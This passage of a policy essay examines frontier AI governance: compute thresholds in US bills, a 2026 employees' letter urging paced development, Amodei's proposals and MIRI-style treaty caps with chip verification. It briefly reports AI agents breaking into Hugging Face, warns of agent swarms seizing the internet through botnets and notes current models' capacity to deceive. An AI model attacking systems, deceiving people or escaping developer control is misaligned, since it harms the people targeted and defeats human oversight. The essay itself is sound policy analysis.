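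S. 5616, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, covered data centres as well as models and defined a data centre by its computing capacity. The bill lapsed with that Congress two weeks later. A capacity threshold can identify the machines before anyone has decided what to train on them. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, exactly the reporting threshold for clusters in President Biden's revoked order, and it needs 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under that order, anyone able to finish such a run within a month on one cluster would already have had to report that cluster to the government. The requirement would also have covered many clusters that only serve customers.

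Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers who train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. A safety group had already complained that the sponsors' June draft, which proposed blocking state laws for three years, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

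The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to only about 17 months of growth if training runs grow fivefold a year (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore now covers roughly the part of the field that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covered a year and a half ago. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by mid-2025. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the example cluster costs about $140 million, which is still more than universities and most start-ups can afford. More of them will be able to afford it as chips improve. The Commission can change its threshold for this reason, and a California agency has to review the state's definitions every year.

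### Whether training compute tracks danger

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute defended training compute as a proxy for how powerful a model is. The laws also depend on the assumption that models above the compute threshold are more likely to be dangerous than those below it.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), made a modest case for using a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. The filter takes little effort to apply, and a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary tests. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. If she is right, the problem will be risky models that the filter misses.

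Much of the evidence since then supports Hooker. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, can add ability with little additional compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3 using about 5% of the chip-hours that V3 had taken. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a competition for the best mathematics students in American schools, and R1 solved 80%. The combined training compute stayed well below even the European threshold.

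Using more computation at inference also makes models more capable. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much computation to answer. Its parameters were the same both times, so a threshold based on training compute could not capture the difference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise powerful partly because there were many of them.

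Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, passes on ability at very little cost. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which the example cluster could perform in a quarter of a second. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14. The new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of competition problems, though its added training was narrow and focused on mathematics. Including the open model's original training, the total was about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, again below every threshold in the table. New York's legislators anticipated this problem, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distillation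 cost more than $5 million.

GPT-5 is the most awkward case for compute thresholds because, by OpenAI's own assessment, a smaller training run probably produced a more dangerous model. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for help with biological and chemical weapons, but as a precaution it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high risk.

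A threshold works better if regulators use it to decide which companies to cover. If OpenAI crossed 10<sup>26</sup> with GPT-4.5, as seems likely, a rule covering all of its later work would have included GPT-5 whatever its size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 partly takes this approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

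DeepSeek could have escaped such a rule for years, since V3 was far below the threshold. Compute is therefore a fair guide to which companies will reach a dangerous ability first, but it doesn't reliably show who will have it a year later. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

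### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The two-paragraph statement ends with a single request, that Washington back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories see a real risk that it will speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They name no compute threshold, date or event that should trigger a slowdown.

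On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The blogger Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The first twenty names on the website include only one head of a company, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, along with several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines.

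Anthropic supplied almost half of the early signatures, while Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent. thezvi reprints a count from the evening of 28 July that divides the signatures by staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These figures are rough because LinkedIn's numbers include people in sales and other departments whom the organisers may never have approached. More than 90% of employees at each of these three companies hadn't signed, perhaps because they disagreed, were cautious or didn't hear in time.

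Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. On 4 June, Anthropic had already become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording. The companies' support makes the letter weaker evidence of a staff revolt. A commenter on thezvi's post observed that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and here much of management already agreed.

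Signatories can mean different things by the same request. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and that "they don't want a pause". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". thezvi thinks the organisers chose the word "pace" over "pause", and asked only for preparation, so that people with such different views could sign. As a result, a government could grant the request in full and still not know when to slow anything down.

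### What the tools could be

The statement does not define the tools. One would be a measure of what is to be controlled, which is how much AI research AI systems already do and how much they speed it up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy framework published by OpenAI would make a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, responsible for measuring this. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wants developers to begin by disclosing more about their training runs and their internal use of models. Tim Fist, an outside commentator on the letter, would start with the government's capacity to monitor development and better enforcement of chip export controls.

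Rivals who agree to slow down also need a way to check that each is complying. Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to the letter by sharing some of the institute's research. According to that research, others can exactly reproduce the numbers inside a running model if the developer reports enough detail. An inspector could then repeat a small part of a computation to check whether the chips had done what their owner claimed.

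Amodei first signed a general request, then proposed a specific plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

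In the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access much like an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI soon followed. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified. Until laws are in place, Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

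Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This explains what people would do with the time better than the 2023 letter did. But if today's models are already a "gold mine" for safety research, researchers could study them just as well during a full pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives other reasons for not stopping, namely that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains this belief about safety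 or says whether he would accept a pause that bound everyone.

The second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Independent bodies would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two principles concern speed. They would limit recursive self-improvement and require companies to meet safety standards before advancing their models further.

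The limit Amodei suggests is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build a more advanced one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. The effect depends on how fast the work would otherwise go. If a company needs six months to build a successor once the new model starts helping, a 90-day wait makes the cycle half as long again. If automation cuts the six months to one, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Even if the work took no time at all, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations a year, while Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The rule therefore slows a runaway process much more than it slows present development. It doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, and people and older models can keep working on the next one during the wait.

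### Too weak, or written by those it should restrain

Nate Soares of MIRI called the employees' statement decent "by the standards of 2024". He objected that it opened by promising a better future when experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is small or very large. He argued that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would close it. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help against machines that were improving themselves, and thought the signatories should have asked for the option to stop before machines reached that point.

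Critics made similar points about Amodei's November essay, in statements that Common Dreams collected in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The arithmetic of the waiting period supports his claim for all but the most extreme speeds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time, because no one knows how to reliably determine what a model might do later. Under such a system, companies could continue as before with official approval.

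The embedded evaluators have a milder form of the same weakness. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government backs them with serious penalties. thezvi reported that by December the companies were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, in order to protect commercial secrets.

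Other objectors worry that the companies would collude. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better models could look much like that. Customers would get worse products for longer while the companies saved money. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems even as he signed the statement, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would remove most of this difficulty because the companies would not be making a private agreement, though they would still try to influence the law's terms.

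Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the terms and keep out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei says a good deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Thresholds answer part of his objection, because a start-up that spends less than $100 million on training would fall below them, though it would exceed them if it later tried to catch up with the leaders.

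So far there is more evidence of incumbents seeking light rules for themselves than heavy ones for newcomers. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in the autumn would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Baker Botts. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked Amodei's essay but pointed out that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it contained none of the essay's stronger measures. Amodei has since promised to make such a law one of his top priorities,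 with states free to go further in most areas. A fairly direct test of that promise will be whether Anthropic's lobbyists back a bill that contains his five principles.

### The response in Washington

The US government was already holding back individual models when the employees wrote to it. Nolan reported that in the two months before their statement, the Trump administration used export controls to keep Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that it did so with few published rules. Altman said on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

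President Trump rejected a general slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is the official measure closest so far to the international effort the employees requested, but it gives neither country a way to slow development.

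*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 midterms, and that an NBC exit poll found AI and data centres had mattered a lot to more than half of voters. Members of both parties support mandatory risk rules for frontier developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Trump can veto what Congress passes (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January, including S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

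## International caps on training compute

A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, whereas the thresholds in current laws only add duties for developers who cross them. A cap in one country would give developers a reason to work in another, so people who propose caps usually want a treaty.

Governments are far from agreeing on an international cap on training compute. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, opened for signature in September 2024 and sets no limit on compute. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), countries that signed the convention took on no duties specific to general-purpose models.

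### Four proposals

The signatories of a 2023 open letter called for a treaty under which countries would jointly limit the compute used to train any one model, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. Countries would pool money and researchers in a safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre. They would also offer access to safe models over the internet, to reduce the incentive to race, and a commission would monitor compliance. The letter gives no figure for the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Tolga Bilge's draft treaty from the same year has similar institutions but sets two numerical limits. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is slightly more than GPT-4's total.

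*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed much lower limits. Countries would require developers of models above a "Danger Threshold" of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to show that they had safeguards such as outside audits and protection against theft. Countries would ban civilian and military models above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This ban would cover possession and use as well as training, so OpenAI would have had to switch GPT-4 off. Countries would also ban human-level AI regardless of its training compute.

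Miotti's treaty text defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers already did most of their training with faster 16-bit numbers. Read literally, the cap would hardly restrict those runs. The treaty also starts without inspectors. Countries promise only to report their own large concentrations of hardware, a term the text doesn't define, and to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency.

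Scholefield and her co-authors propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" with no fixed cap. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would choose a compute threshold. Models above it would need audits during development, and if an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would not forbid a harmless model just because it is large. But the decision to pause would depend on the tests, and Scholefield and her co-authors quote the British institute's statement that tests can't yet be used to certify a system as safe. Each institute might also have full access only to models from its own country, in which case China would have to trust American tests of American models.

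The most detailed draft comes from MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit that turned from technical research to policy in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unrestricted, require supervision of those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and ban larger ones. It would cap further training of a finished model at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Unlike Miotti's proposal, it would let people keep using existing models. It counts operations in whatever number format the chips use, which closes the 32-bit gap.

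| Proposal | Free | Supervised | Forbidden | Who can move the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | No figure | No figure | Above a limit that falls over time | Not specified |
| Miotti (2023) | Below 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Yearly conference, later an agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Below a line the institutes set | Above that line | Models the institutes judge too risky | National AI safety institutes |
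| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Below 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Above 10<sup>24</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

The proposals differ on exceptions. Bilge's laboratory would be allowed to train models that nobody else could, and Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a similar consortium in a separate policy paper. Such a laboratory might attract good researchers and give countries a reason to join. But if the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to control a more powerful model, that applies to an international laboratory too. Scholefield and colleagues reject the exemption. In MIRI's draft, a technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety tests, but either the United States or China could veto the exception.

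MIRI wrote the first version of its draft treaty after members of Congress asked what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It modelled the opening article on Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to its *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft that came out in May. In the NPT article, nuclear powers promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help others get them. MIRI's version goes further by requiring each country to prevent the development of superintelligence on its own territory and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere.

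The reason is the NPT's record. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, whereas MIRI expects that a single superintelligence would be fatal. Leaving the NPT requires three months' notice, but MIRI's draft requires twelve, during which the other members could make sure the departing country doesn't keep the means to build a superintelligence.

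### What the numbers mean for inspectors

The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators would pass Miotti's Danger Threshold in 25 seconds and MIRI's 10<sup>22</sup> line in about 4 minutes. It would reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 7 hours. A forbidden run could therefore start and finish between an inspector's evening visit and one the next morning. At a site of this size, inspectors would have to approve runs in advance and monitor the machines all the time.

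They would also have to account for nearly all of the site's computing. If the owner secretly diverted 1% of the cluster, or 1,000 accelerators, those chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a fast 8-bit number format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one.

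The supervised range would still include many ordinary research projects. At $2 per accelerator-hour, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP costs about $14,000 and 10<sup>24</sup> about $1.4 million. Under MIRI's draft, a university team with a $15,000 training run would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the computing site. An earlier version treated 30 days without an answer as approval, but the later one requires both signatures. An agency would need a huge staff to review every such run, or it would have to grant broad exemptions. Miotti's lower threshold would affect even more people, since a single H100 can perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a month.

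### Why a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, the time for it to fall 100-fold, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, is:

years = log 100 ÷ log *r*

After that time, someone could train a model as capable as those at MIRI's cap without supervision. Unmonitored hardware poses the same problem. MIRI estimates that most home computers have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of an H100, so the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, is up to 160 times as fast as a home computer. Once training required 160 times less compute, a home computer could do what that cluster can do now.

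| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | From 16 H100s to a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Scher and colleagues use 3-fold a year, a figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which measured how much compute language models needed to predict text equally well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites later estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. A model can become much better at mathematics or programming without predicting ordinary text much better.

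As a rough check, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took less than a sixth as much compute to train, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.9-fold a year. The true figure should be higher, because V3 was the better model. Its successor R1, released a month later, was far stronger at mathematics for little extra compute. So 3-fold a year looks more like a minimum than a middle estimate, although one pair of models isn't enough to be sure.

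As a remedy, Miotti proposed a yearly conference in Geneva to review the cap. If the rate were 16-fold, the cap would be 16 times too loose by the next conference. Heim and Koessler suggested revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days. The change would last longer only if the United States and China agreed to keep it.

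Lowering the cap can't work forever, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but argue that if countries limited only compute, AI would keep improving through algorithms. They also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. Ho estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself, equal to about two years' progress at the rate of 3-fold a year.

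This is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. The further-training cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would probably have narrowly stopped R1, whose extra training took roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It would not have stopped the Stanford distillation run, which used about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Only the research ban could cover a run that small, and inspectors would have had less than half an hour to notice it.

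A research ban could also violate American law. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. He concedes that it is still uncertain whether the Act is constitutional, because the main court case ended before it reached the Supreme Court.

### Counting chips and checking their work

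In MIRI's draft, verification starts with a register of chips. Within 120 days, each country would find all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, put them in declared facilities and list the chips, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership.

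New chips would be fairly easy to count. In his talk, Scher guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents by their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

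Inspectors would then have to work out what the registered chips are doing. They could station staff at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also spot-check the owner's log with the rerunning method Bourgon described. If 1% of the entries were false, about 300 randomly chosen checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). Spot checks of the log would not detect chips that are missing from the register.

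Software or circuits inside the chips could make inspection easier, but the owner might be a government with the skill to tamper with them. Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take two to five years to develop. Where inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This would be safe, but very expensive for companies that serve customers from the same machines.

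### Training spread over many sites

Someone might avoid the register by dividing a run among many clusters of 16 chips. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work on one job as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors still have to detect the split. At the speeds the drafters assume, 24 such clusters, with chips worth about $12 million in total, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a month. Matching the compute of Grok 4 within a year would take about 1,000 clusters, with chips worth about $500 million. These figures ignore the time chips lose waiting for data from other sites, which can be very long.

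In ordinary training, groups of chips process different data and then exchange corrections to all the parameters before the next step. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves about 180 gigabytes. MIRI's draft automatically treats chips as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, each exchange would take about a minute. With four million tokens per step, the run has about 460,000 steps, so communication alone would take ten months.

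Better methods can remove most of this delay. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that groups of chips training small models could work separately for 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. If that worked equally well for the larger model, the ten months would shrink to about 15 hours.

Memory is also an obstacle because each group needs its own copy of the model. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,460 gigabytes for this model, while the draft allows an unmonitored cluster only 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The model exceeds the limit only slightly, and a smaller one trained on more text would fit. Barnett, a co-author of MIRI's draft, suggests tighter memory limits, a lower limit on cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He admits that lower limits would make inspections more intrusive and that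 a skilled opponent might disguise the traffic.

For now, training spread across scattered hardware looks more useful for breaking a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP than for catching up with the largest models. The gap between such training runs and the largest models would matter less each year as compute requirements fall.

### Secret projects

A government could also keep an entire cluster off the register, possibly using chips smuggled into China, which may have no official record. If inspectors found 99% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 6,600, in one cluster at 40% utilisation, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under five days, though they would need six years to match Grok 4's training compute. Scher and colleagues want to find old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden,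 not on their share of the total.

Governments that expect a treaty might hide chips before it begins. To find them, the draft combines several sources of information, including sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, whistleblowers who are rewarded and protected, and each country's own spies. A country that suspects a hidden site could request an inspection at short notice. Scher still named small data centres and secret research as weak points of the plan.

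To detect secret research, inspectors would interview scientists and track where they work. Scher estimated that the leading AI companies had only 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and that about 100,000 people might matter, counting hardware companies and others. If they disappeared into a government project, people could notice. But this method depends on people doing the research, and by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI systems were helping to build their successors.

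That development also weakens the case for allowing continued use of existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed it because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Barnett argues that once a model can substantially speed up AI research, governments have to control inference too, which is much harder because a single copy runs on so few chips. The parameters of the largest open-weight models occupy about one terabyte, so they would fit in the memory of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster. If Amodei is right about current models, a cap on training alone would already leave open an important route to superintelligence.

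### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign an agreement. They estimate that an American halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

If both signed, they could put strong pressure on other countries. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, while countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the NPT.

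Members could use sanctions against a country that kept building and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its facilities. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that inspections and a procedure for disputes give them alternatives. This argument is reasonable when the target is a small state with one large data centre, but much less convincing when it is a nuclear power, because an attack on its territory could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

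MIRI's proposal accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes the book for arguing far less fully for two of its claims than for the danger itself. Those claims are that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now.

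The drafters justify the timing of a cap by arguing that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Waiting also makes a later cap harder to enforce. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. His argument gives even governments that don't yet want a cap a reason to prepare for one, because registers and inspection methods take time to build.

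MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits. The hotline for AI incidents that they agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither country has agreed to report its training runs to the other.

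### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An organisation that can inspect every large data centre, track researchers and switch off chips could itself become dangerous. MIRI's draft would also let the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. Other countries might join its discussions but would have no vote.

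Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They also propose narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Those who don't would be accepting surveillance of research and computing to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

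The vetoes stop either superpower from using the organisation against the other, but they also let each shield itself from inspection. Short-notice inspections need the council's approval, and council decisions need the agreement of every member. As the draft stands, the United States could block an inspection of a suspected American site, and China a Chinese one. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI cites as its model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours.

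## Prohibiting superintelligence instead of limiting compute

A compute cap restricts AI capabilities less as training methods improve, which is why MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research. A ban on superintelligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do. It would cover a superintelligence that took 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, but not a harmless model that took 10<sup>27</sup>. But regulators could not enforce the ban just by counting operations, so someone would have to define superintelligence well enough for a court to recognise it.

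### The one-sentence statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

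More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter soon after the launch. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures ranging from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

The proposed ban on superintelligence is narrower than the pause demanded in the 2023 letter, but it has no end date. Developers could keep training models larger than GPT-4, or larger than any in existence, as long as the models fell short of superintelligence. People can sign whether they like or despise today's chatbots, which probably helps explain the range of signatories.

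Neither condition specifies how it would be measured or who would decide that it had been met. The scientific condition requires agreement that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so a researcher who thought the technical problem solved could still object if she distrusted the companies. Even if scientists agreed, the public could refuse, perhaps out of concern for jobs. Engineers usually establish that a machine is safe by testing prototypes, which this ban would forbid, so any consensus would have to rest on theory and on evidence from weaker systems. Supporters can answer that nobody should build superintelligence unless someone can make a convincing case for its safety in advance.

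Dean Ball, who has argued for regulating companies instead of models, objected that the statement didn't explain how to carry out a prohibition, and said that carrying one out would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. Within a year, two members of Congress had tried to work them out, though there is no evidence that the statement prompted them.

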